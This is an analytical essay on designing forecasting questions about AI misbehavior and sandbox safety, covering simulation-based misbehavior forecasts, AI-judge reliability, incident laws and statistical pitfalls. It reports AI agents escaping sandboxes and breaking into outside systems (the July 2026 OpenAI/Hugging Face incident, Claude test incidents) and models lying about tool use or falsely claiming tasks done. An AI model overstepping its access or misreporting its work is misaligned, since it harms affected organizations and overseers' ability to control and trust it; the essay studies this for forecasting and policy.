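The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) had a median error factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, a difference of a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which they expect to be fixable.

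The simulation was good at predicting whether misbehavior would rise or fall. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of challenging prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did in seven. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. Only four of the 13 large changes involved GPT-5.4, the one model with registered forecasts. The simulation got all four right, and the challenging prompts got two.

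### A simple baseline that was hard to beat

The simulation did less well against the assumption that nothing would change, which meant using the previous model's actual rate of each misbehavior as the forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation scored better on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and its average score was no better.

The simulation's estimate was closer than the previous rate for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. OpenAI emphasizes the large changes because they matter most when deciding whether to release a model. That is reasonable, but nobody knows before the release which rates will change that much, so a forecaster should probably start from the previous rate and use the simulation to adjust it.

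The average score also depended heavily on a few common kinds of misbehavior:

| Rate per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |

The simulation predicted lying about tools better than the previous rates did, but it predicted fabricated facts worse by about the same amount. In the registered data, someone had entered the previous rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268. With that error, the simulation had the better average score. With the correct figure, the previous rates did slightly better, though neither difference was statistically significant. Question writers who quote a baseline should state what happens if the figure turns out to be wrong.

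### What the simulation cannot measure

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure misbehavior that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations. Many of the sandbox failures that worry people most could be at least that rare.

The main results also exclude companies' ChatGPT accounts, software that uses the models directly, and the coding agent Codex. A separate experiment replayed about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the researchers wanted to predict, so a second model simulated the responses of the agent's tools. When the second model had access to the original session, the code and records of past responses, another model could barely distinguish the simulated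 sessions from real ones.

Sessions like these could show how often an agent attempts something forbidden. But another model would only be predicting the outcome of an attempted escape, so a tester would still have to run those attempts against the real sandbox to find out whether it stops them.

### A good resolution source that outsiders can't check

Question writers benefit when misbehavior is measured the same way before and after a release, because the definition is settled before anyone knows the result and forecasters can see earlier rates from the same procedure. If the judge makes similar mistakes both times, comparing the two rates is less misleading than looking at either one alone.

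The question still has to name the weeks it covers. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates typically varied more while a model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the system. A fixed measurement also doesn't show what the rate would have been without a safety measure. To estimate the measure's effect, OpenAI could replay the same conversations with and without it.

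However, outsiders can't repeat any of this, because the conversations are private. They have to trust OpenAI's count, and OpenAI can decide not to publish the next one.

Public conversations are a partial substitute for private ones. The researchers repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share their chats. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found much larger errors for the misbehavior most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat is mostly short chats without tools, so it would be a poor source for a question about sandboxing.

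### AI judges

These rates depend on AI judges because a million conversations are too many for people to read, and changing a judge's instructions can change the measured rates greatly. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check the same 30,000 responses twice for signs of evaluation awareness. The first set of instructions defined four levels and told the judge to choose the lower level when in doubt. The second asked for a score from 0 to 100 and defined only the two ends of the scale. For trained versions of the Olmo 3 models, the judge flagged 3–6% of responses under the first set and 57–67% under the second.

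The researchers then read 80 responses that had scored 0 under the strict scoring instructions and at least 75 under the loose ones. Only four explicitly mentioned an evaluation. Most of the others discussed the role or instructions the model had received, so the loose scoring instructions had mostly measured something else. The researchers didn't check either version against human raters, so the strict rate could also be wrong.

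Changing the model behind the judge may matter less. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models by how often each one misbehaved, this change reversed the order of only five of the 105 pairs. But both judges were OpenAI models, and every misbehavior rate could change without affecting the ranking.

An intervention can also make a judge less reliable. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that additional training can make a model give incoherent answers to safety prompts, and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. The choice of judge could change the conclusion about whether the training had affected safety.

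Even a judge that makes the same errors throughout can hide a real effect. Suppose a sandbox cuts harmful actions from 4% of tasks to 1%. The judge catches 90% of the harmful tasks but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The measured rates are

- without the sandbox: 0.9 × 4% + 0.02 × 96% ≈ 5.5%
- with the sandbox: 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.9%.

When harm is rare, false alarms can make up most of the cases a judge reports, which can make a reduction in misbehavior look smaller than it is. If the true reduction is 75% but the measured reduction is 48%, a question asking whether misbehavior will fall by at least half would resolve No.

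If an AI judge scores the responses, the question should specify the judge's model version and full instructions, and the tester should keep the outputs so that somebody can judge them again. OpenAI had to recalculate GPT-5's results on the challenging prompts because its judges had changed since it first published the results. People should also check a random sample of responses by hand, including some that the judge passed. A simple program can replace the AI judge for some outcomes, such as whether an agent deleted a planted file.

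### Candidate measures for sandboxing

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted files deleted or leaked in a test, with and without the sandbox | The sandbox's effect on completed harm | Attacks that the testers didn't think of, and changes in behavior when the agent recognizes the test |
| Forbidden actions attempted in the same test | The agent's tendency to misbehave | Whether the sandbox stops the attempts |
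| Escapes during a deliberate attack | The strength of the barrier | Harm through routes that the sandbox allows, such as uploads to an approved server |
| Permission prompts per session | How often the agent interrupts its user | Harm of any kind |
| Forbidden actions attempted in replayed coding sessions | Likely behavior on realistic work | Whether the real sandbox would hold, and very rare failures |
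| Harmful actions in real sessions before and after a company adopts the sandbox | Behavior in actual use | What would have happened without the sandbox, since models and tasks also change, and anything the judge overlooks |
| Publicly reported incidents | Harm serious enough for someone to report | Harm that nobody notices or discloses |

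## Incident reports and rare failures

A detailed report of one incident can show that a kind of failure happens outside tests, and often why it happened. A collection of reports also gives a minimum count of incidents. Finding out whether sandboxing makes incidents rarer also requires knowing how many agents ran with and without a sandbox, and what share of incidents anybody noticed. Incident reports rarely include either figure.

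### Voluntary databases

A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone about alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. Most reports are news articles, and editors group those about the same event under one incident number. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and group news articles from around the world. The OECD separates incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, from hazards, in which harm could plausibly have followed.

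A resolver can look up the count in either database in minutes, but both counts depend on what journalists cover. An escape that a company doesn't disclose won't appear. Editors also add events late, so the total for 2027 will probably be higher in 2029 than in January 2028. A question should therefore give the date on which the resolver will check the database.

### What the law counts as an incident

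Laws can require companies to report incidents that would never reach a newspaper. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
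- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means a single event, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behavior don't count.

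An agent that gets out of a sandbox without hurting anyone or causing enormous damage could therefore count only under the provision on deception.

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same four categories, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

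The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It sets no billion-dollar minimum, so a damaging break-in that fell short of California's definition might still count. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

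Companies' reports under these laws are mostly confidential, which limits their use as resolution sources:

| Source | Deadline for reporting | What outsiders can expect to see | Could a question resolve on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | None | Each incident, with links to the news reports | Yes, on a stated date |
| OECD monitor | None | Groups of news articles, and counts over time | Yes, on a stated date, though new software could change the count |
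| California's SB 53 | 15 days | A yearly anonymized summary for the legislature and governor, from January 2027 | Only on statewide figures |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A yearly anonymized summary for the governor and legislative leaders, from January 2028 | Only on statewide figures, if the state releases them |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | No required publication of individual reports | Not on the reports themselves |

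"Will California's first summary record at least one critical safety incident?" could work as a question if its resolution criteria also covered a late summary or one without a count. A question about whether the summary will record an incident involving a sandboxed agent almost certainly wouldn't work, because California exempts the incident reports from its public records law and the reporting form may not cover safeguards. The form must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it needn't include which safeguards were in place.

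California's yearly figures may also be hard to compare. Each summary covers the incidents that the state's Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since the previous summary, so an incident from December 2026 could appear in the summary for the following year. The office must review developers' reports but may choose which reports from the public to review. It can also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead, even one that doesn't require them to report anything to California. The number of reports could then fall without any change in the number of incidents.

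The definitions may change too. Another state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats how to sort incident information as one of the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A broader definition would produce more reports even if nothing else changed, so a question that compares two years needs a rule for how it resolves if the law is amended between them.

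### How to classify the July 2026 incident

OpenAI's request followed an incident that shows how much these definitions matter. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in. Days later OpenAI announced that its own agents had broken in during an internal test of hacking ability.

An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That exclusion may not apply, because it covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and this one measured hacking. Careful readers could disagree, so a question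 that used the law's definition would be open to the same dispute. A question that resolved on the state's decision would have a clear answer, but a No would mean only that the incident fell outside the law.

Forecasters could also disagree about whether the agents were in a sandbox. KQED describes an environment whose only route to the internet was through an internal service that fetched software packages. That environment was a sandbox if the word means one that limits which networks an agent can reach, but not if it requires complete isolation.

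A harder case comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents where Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. A question about sandbox escapes has to state whether an intended barrier counts if it was never in place. Mistakes like this should count if the question is whether a company's sandboxing practice works, but not if it is whether the sandbox software works.

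The number of incidents depends on the unit. July's events could count as one incident, because one developer's agents broke into one other company. They could also count as three, the number of models involved according to a Bloomberg report that KQED cites, or about 700, the number of agents that took part. A workable rule is to count one incident for each pair of developer and affected organization, and another for the same pair only after a gap of, say, 14 days.

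Even the date is uncertain. Mission Local places the events between June and July but reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. A question about the first half of 2026 would need to specify whether an incident is dated by when it began, when it was detected or when it was disclosed.

Four accounts of the incident appeared over four months, and they can be used to answer different questions. Hugging Face described the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had publicly connected it to its own test, so a question about harm by an AI company's own agents would have resolved No if it had closed that evening. OpenAI's account followed within days. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which was based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices and covered events from 26 June to 13 July.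 According to Mission Local, they had agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so the most detailed outside account can't settle a question about the sandbox. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the break-in (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). That claim is an allegation, and a judgment may take years.

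The resolution criteria should say whose account settles the question and on what date. I would accept either company's public confirmation that a break-in happened. Neither company is a neutral source on whether weak safeguards caused it, so that question should probably wait for a court or an investigator whose remit includes the safeguards.

### Three ways that counts mislead

Suppose all the definitions are settled, and a resolver has reliable counts for two years. The number of known incidents in each year is still a product of three quantities:

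known incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents detected

A safety measure is supposed to lower incidents per unit of use, but the other two can change just as much.

Suppose agents do 1 million tasks in the first year and 3 million in the second, while incidents rise from 12 to 18. The question "Will there be fewer incidents in the second year?" resolves No, even though the rate halved from 12 to 6 per million tasks. A question about the rate can resolve only if someone publishes a usage figure, and most developers don't publish the number of tasks their agents do.

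The amount of use should also include only tasks where the incident could have happened. Anthropic found its first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, a deliberately broad set that included many unrelated to hacking. Three incidents in 141,000 is about 2 per 100,000, while four in 481 million is less than 1 per 100 million. Switching from the first denominator to the second would lower the calculated rate by a factor of about 2,600.

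Better detection can hide a drop in incidents. If 40 incidents occur and a company detects 30% of them, it knows of 12. If a new sandbox cuts the true number to 20 but better monitoring raises detection to 60%, the company still knows of 12. If the sandbox had prevented fewer incidents, the known count would have risen. This problem is likely because companies often introduce sandboxes and monitoring together.

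Anthropic's count rose from three incidents to four because it searched more transcripts. Its first scan had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and in August 2026 the company found an incident from January among them. A much larger search later found no others of similar or greater severity, which makes the total of four more credible than the earlier total of three.

Differences in detection also make comparisons between companies unfair. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. By September, Meta had disclosed one too. A ranking by number of disclosed incidents would rate the companies that had looked hardest, or been most open, as the worst. To adjust for detection, an evaluator could hide staged incidents in a company's logs and measure what share its monitoring finds. If it finds 15 of 50, dividing the number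 of known incidents by 0.3 gives a rough estimate of the total, provided real incidents are about as easy to spot as staged ones.

Incident counts can fall by chance even when use and detection stay the same. Suppose a company adopts a sandbox and incidents fall from 12 one year to 6 the next. If the sandbox did nothing, each of the 18 incidents was equally likely to happen in either year, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 24% of the time. A fall from 12 to 3 or from 30 to 15 would be much stronger evidence, since chance produces a gap that large only about 4% of the time in each case, even though 30 to 15 is the same proportional drop as 12 to 6.

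These figures assume that incidents are independent, but they often aren't. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. When a single mistake can cause several incidents, counts swing more from year to year, and a halving is even weaker evidence.

### What zero failures can show

A count of zero failures is stronger evidence that a safety measure works when the measure had more chances to fail.

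If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that gives at least a 5% chance of this result is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

An agent that completes 1,000 trials without escaping its sandbox could still have a true escape rate of up to about 0.3%. If a company then gave that agent a million tasks, it would escape about 3,000 times at that rate. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million trials without an escape.

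Imperfect detection raises the upper limit on the true escape rate. If monitoring catches only half of escapes, zero detected escapes in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The rule also applies only to the conditions tested, so a thousand ordinary coding tasks provide little evidence about deliberate attacks.

A question about zero incidents can still be useful if it includes the number of trials. A Yes to "Will the sandbox have no escapes in 3,000 attempts by an outside team?" would put the upper limit on the escape rate at about 0.1% for attempts like those. A Yes to "Will the developer report no escapes in 2027?" would not set a limit, because nobody outside the company knows how many chances the agents had to escape or how carefully anyone checked.

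### Questions about catastrophic harm

For catastrophes, each year counts as one trial, so there are very few trials. By the exact version of the formula, ten years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 26%. Showing from experience alone that the risk is below 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and AI systems would have to stay the same throughout.

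The evidence about a safeguard is weaker still. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% if the safeguard is useless and 0.5% if it works. The chance of a harmless year is then 99% in the first case and 99.5% in the second. After a harmless year, someone who started out 50% sure that the safeguard works should be about 50.1% sure. A No on "Will AI cause a catastrophe in 2028?" therefore gives almost no information about any safeguard, though the question may still be worth asking as a forecast of risk.

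Question writers can get more evidence from smaller failures, such as unauthorized access to another company's systems, because there are enough of them to count. But a safeguard may work better on small failures than on large ones. Suppose that of 100 escapes, 99 are accidents that do little harm and one is deliberate and could do enormous harm. A sandbox that stops 90 of the accidents but not the deliberate escape cuts the number of escapes by 90% without reducing the worst risk. A question about smaller incidents should therefore separate them by cause, or at least by how much effort the agent needed to get past the barrier.

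Harm may also be absent because the models aren't yet able to cause it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where models pursue aims their developer didn't intend. It argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm. A year without harm would fit either claim, so it is weak evidence for the safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues, who call their October review "relatively lightweight", had only the report to go on and did no new test of the safeguards.

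A hypothetical example shows why the reason for an absence of incidents matters. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic in a given year, and an attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding if nothing stops it. Safeguards that stop half of such attempts lower the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%, so a harmless year is almost certain with or without them. If the next model is equally likely to make an attempt but has a 50% chance of succeeding, the risk rises to 5% without the safeguards and 2.5% with them. Nobody could have predicted this increase from the old model's harmless years, which also provide almost no evidence about whether the safeguards stop half of all attempts, nearly all of them or none.

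The limitations in Anthropic's report include a similar concern that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A question about whether Anthropic's safeguards work would be better resolved by having skilled people attack them, with whatever help a more capable model would have, than by waiting to see whether the current models cause harm.

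## How past questions about AI became ambiguous

Even experienced question writers write flawed questions. Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems, according to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*. Other questions resolve on schedule but don't answer what people wanted to know. Many of these failures have the same few causes, and one more sentence in the criteria would often have prevented them.

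### Six common faults

*Best practices for question writing*, part of an online dictionary of AI forecasting, lists six faults. Each could easily spoil a question about sandboxing:

| Fault | What goes wrong | A sandboxing question with this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A key term has several meanings | "Will sandboxed agents behave better in 2027?" |
| Underspecification | The criteria don't cover a possible outcome | "Will a study find that sandboxing reduces misbehavior?", when a study finds that it does for one model but not for another |
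| Spurious resolution | An event fits the wording but not the intention | "Will an agent escape a sandbox in 2027?", when a student breaks a homemade sandbox for a class |
| Trivial pathway | Something unrelated mostly decides the answer | "Will a company report that its sandbox survived 10,000 attacks?", which depends mainly on whether any company runs and publishes such a test |
| Badly set parameter | The threshold makes the answer almost certain | "Will sandboxing prevent 100% of harmful actions?" |
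| Bad incentive | The best-scoring answer isn't the honest one | "Will an escaped agent cause human extinction by 2030?", since nobody could collect a reward for a correct Yes |

One of the dictionary's examples is whether a journal article will find that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. An article might find that the software makes fewer errors in some settings but more in most, and the criteria don't cover that case. Another example is the question of when an AI without built-in knowledge will play Angry Birds better than any human. Performance in the yearly competition was declining because so few people cared about it, so forecasters mostly had to predict whether anyone would try.

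Ambiguity and underspecification lead to disputes and annulments. Other faults are harder to notice because the question may resolve without any argument. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, calls a question "misaligned" if its wording no longer matches what the asker cares about. Fixing ambiguity can cause misalignment. For example, replacing "misbehaves" with "deletes a planted file" prevents disputes about what counts, but it leaves out every other kind of misbehavior.

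### When a company replaces its own risk scale

The survey described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) had several of these faults. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 respondents predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey covered five benchmarks, OpenAI's risk ratings, the revenue of AI companies and public concern about technology.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, rated the dangers of its models before safeguards as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. For each area, the organizers asked whether OpenAI would report a model at a higher level by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results with the organizers.

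| Risk area | Starting level | Level needed for Yes | Median forecast | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes |
| CBRN | Medium | High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | N/A |

(In their progress report of May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues give the starting levels as Low for CBRN and Medium for cybersecurity. Those two look swapped, because a question about reaching Medium in cybersecurity would already have had its answer.)

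In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with one that covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved persuasion to other policies, such as limits on using its tools for political campaigning. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions could still be resolved only because OpenAI had already rated one model Medium in each area. Binksmith and colleagues announced in May that the persuasion and CBRN questions would resolve as ambiguous. The persuasion question did, but the final table lists the CBRN question as resolved Yes.

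Epoch AI's explanation relies on the old framework's definition of High, which a model met if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, or if it helped enough that anyone with basic training in a relevant field could create a CBRN threat. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition. People could reasonably dispute this, since the randomized trial in the summer of 2025 found no clear benefit to novices in the laboratory, though it tested older models.

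There is also a more basic problem. The organizers had asked what OpenAI would *report*, and OpenAI had stopped using the scale. A resolver could have defended any of four decisions:

- Annul the question, because OpenAI no longer rated CBRN risk.
- Resolve it No, because OpenAI never reported a High on the old scale.
- Resolve it Yes if OpenAI rated a model High in the new biological and chemical category.
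- Resolve it Yes if a model met the old definition, whatever OpenAI called it.

Epoch AI's explanation matches the last of these. That keeps to the purpose of the question, but it means the organizers make the judgment instead of OpenAI. Someone who gave the median forecast of 30% would get a Brier score of 0.49 if the question resolved Yes, 0.09 if it resolved No, and no score if it was annulled.

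The choice also affects what people learn from the survey. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help novices. Yet some of them gave low probabilities partly because they expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report a higher risk. That was a sensible reason to give a low forecast about OpenAI's reports, but it isn't evidence about what a model can do. A copy of the question, Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*, has shown a forecast of 10%. Because the question can be read in so many ways, the gap between 10% and 30% may not reflect any disagreement about biology.

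A clause like this would have settled the matter in advance:

> OpenAI's own published rating decides the answer. If OpenAI replaces its framework, a rating of High in any new category that includes biological or chemical threats counts as Yes. If the new framework has no such category, the resolver will annul the question.

An equivalent clause for persuasion would still have led to an annulment, but forecasters would have known the rule from the start. A question about sandboxing needs a similar clause if it relies on a company's own label, because Anthropic, for example, might stop using the term "blocking interventions" next year without changing any sandboxes.

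### Benchmarks with missing or altered tasks

The survey's first benchmark was RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from METR. A score of 0 means the agent didn't improve on its starting code, and a score of 1 means it matched a human expert's solution. The organizers asked respondents to predict the best average score on "the original 7" tasks. The median forecast was 1.1 and the final answer was 1.13, but the final answer came from testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks.

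The two missing tasks could have changed the answer. An average below about 0.68 on them would have pulled the overall score under 1.0, and an average above about 1.38 would have pushed it over 1.2. The highest possible score also depends on which tasks the testers include. The organizers' estimates of the maximum range from 1.25 on one task to 2.53 on another. The average maximum is 1.82 for all seven tasks, but it could be from 1.54 to 2.03 for a set of five.

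Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini if anyone had tested them. The best *published* score therefore depended partly on which models people chose to test, which is a trivial pathway to resolution.

A matching question on Manifold was about the same score, with answers given as ranges such as 1.0–1.2. Its source was AI Digest, the survey's publisher, and any score exactly on a boundary counted in the higher range. Those rules make the question quick to resolve, but traders still had to guess what AI Digest would do about missing tasks. The criteria could have included the rule "If nobody has published a score on all seven tasks, the highest published average on at least five of them will count."

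OSWorld's tasks changed while the question was open. This benchmark tests whether an AI can do simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. An update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, and the benchmark's maintainers have since edited about 10% of the instructions. Another 10% of tasks use live data from the web, so their difficulty can change even if nobody edits them. Forecasters who started from the 2024 record of 24.5% were predicting a score on a test that would change substantially.

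Epoch AI also changed the answer, raising the best score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing the results. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. Computer science students had completed 72.4% of the original tasks, so the correction would have reversed the resolution of "Will AI match the human score by the end of 2025?" from No to Yes.

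Two clauses would have helped here. One fixes the version of the benchmark, and the other sets a date after which corrections no longer count:

> The answer is the highest score published by 31 January 2026 for a test completed in 2025 on the tasks as they stood on 30 November 2024. If nobody has published a 2025 score on those tasks, scores on the latest version will count instead. Later corrections will not change the answer.

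Developers may stop using the old version as soon as a new one appears. Without the second sentence, the question could not be resolved if nobody published a 2025 score on the old tasks.

### Rules that kept two benchmarks clean

The organizers had protected another of their questions against this. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and its creators might have replaced some to keep it current. The organizers therefore stated that only the 40 tasks in the original August 2024 paper would count.

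Binksmith and colleagues also had a useful rule for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with hidden tests that check whether a model has fixed each one. They accepted only single attempts, since programmers at work usually have no hidden tests to show which of several solutions is correct. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues didn't count that score because, according to them, it gave the model credit for the best of five attempts.

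The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a model's score. If a model had an independent 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it would score 50% with one attempt and about 97% with the best of five. Without the rule on attempts, a developer could have raised the record just by running the same model more often.

A single-attempt rule doesn't suit every benchmark. For RE-Bench, the organizers accepted a Claude 3.5 Sonnet score based on 128 attempts at each task, as long as the attempts cost less in total than paying human experts. RE-Bench's automatic scoring identifies the best attempt, and someone trying to make a program faster can usually measure its speed in real work too. A question about attacks on a sandbox should also state how many attempts the attacker gets.

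### Out-of-date starting figures

Background figures don't normally affect how a question resolves, but they strongly affect what people answer. The organizers asked for the combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion.

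Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the old figure gives $14.1 billion, and tripling the newer one gives $19.2 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the answer was $30.4 billion. The old figure probably explains some of the error, but most of it came from underestimating growth.

Some respondents may also have overlooked the word "annualized" and predicted revenue for all of 2025, which would be lower for a growing company. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and two the full year. The other explanations were too vague to tell. A worked example in the question would have prevented this confusion: "If a company earns $1 billion in December, its annualized revenue is $12 billion."

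Then xAI acquired the social network X, whose revenue had nothing to do with the question. The organizers decided to estimate how much of xAI's revenue came from AI, which was sensible but made the answer depend on a judgment that nobody had forecast. They could have excluded "revenue from any business acquired after 30 November 2024" and named whose estimate to use if a company didn't report that revenue separately.

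Other starting figures had similar faults:

- For Cybench, the organizers gave the best score as 35%. They didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast of 62% fell 20 points short of the final 82%.
- For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the starting score of about 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's internal tests, whereas the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI. When Epoch AI tested o3 itself, the highest score was 18.7%. Progress over the year was therefore about 17 points on the mixed figures and 22 on Epoch AI's own.
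- For public concern, the organizers asked what percentage of Americans would name advancing technology as the country's most important problem "by December 31st 2025". The polling firm Gallup asks this repeatedly, so the answer depends on which polls the resolver averages. The 2024 figure was 0.38% for September to December but 0.45% for March to December.

A question about change should use the same tester and procedure before and after. If a company measures its sandbox's escape rate before a change and an outsider measures it afterward, the measured rate could improve even if the sandbox had become weaker. The question should also give the date of each background figure, so that forecasters know when to look for a newer one.

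### A breakthrough that its asker would recognize

Sometimes no published number measures what the question writer wants to know. A Manifold user asked whether OpenAI's Superalignment project would "produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research" before 2027. Superalignment was a team that worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people. For the question to resolve Yes, OpenAI had to announce the breakthrough officially and provide evidence such as a live demonstration, but it could keep the technical details secret.

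The user who wrote the question would also judge it, and promised not to bet because the decision was subjective. That removed the temptation to profit from a biased ruling, but traders still had to predict the user's opinion as well as OpenAI's research.

The standard for one past question was a breakthrough "roughly as significant for alignment as the Transformer was" for deep learning. The Transformer is the network design behind modern language models. Examples included finding and editing the part of GPT-3 that does addition, and demonstrating that a language model was only pretending to be aligned. Other results could qualify on an "I know it when I see it" basis.

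These standards don't fit together well. In the comments, one trader doubted that alignment researchers would see the addition result as a breakthrough, while another commenter called it a huge advance in understanding large models. A third expected the team to produce something the team itself would describe as extremely important, but nothing comparable to the Transformer. The question's writer could have stated that each listed example was sufficient on its own, and could have named some existing results that would and wouldn't have qualified, as one commenter asked.

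None of this affected the outcome, because under another rule the question would resolve No if the team "dissolves or significantly reorganizes" before announcing a breakthrough. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, so the answer had to be No. The market resolved on 17 May, the day the news broke and more than two and a half years before the deadline.

The rule prevented a long dispute over whether a disbanded team could still succeed. It also let a company's reorganization determine how a question about research resolved. A low forecast could therefore reflect doubt about the team's survival rather than its work, just as a low forecast about an experiment could reflect doubt that the results would be published.

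Whether No was a good rule depends on who needed the answer. Someone deciding whether to rely on the team would want its closure to count as a failure. Someone interested in whether the research could succeed would do better with this version:

> If OpenAI confirms that the team no longer exists, its other teams' work on the same problem will count. If OpenAI also ends that work, the resolver will annul the question.

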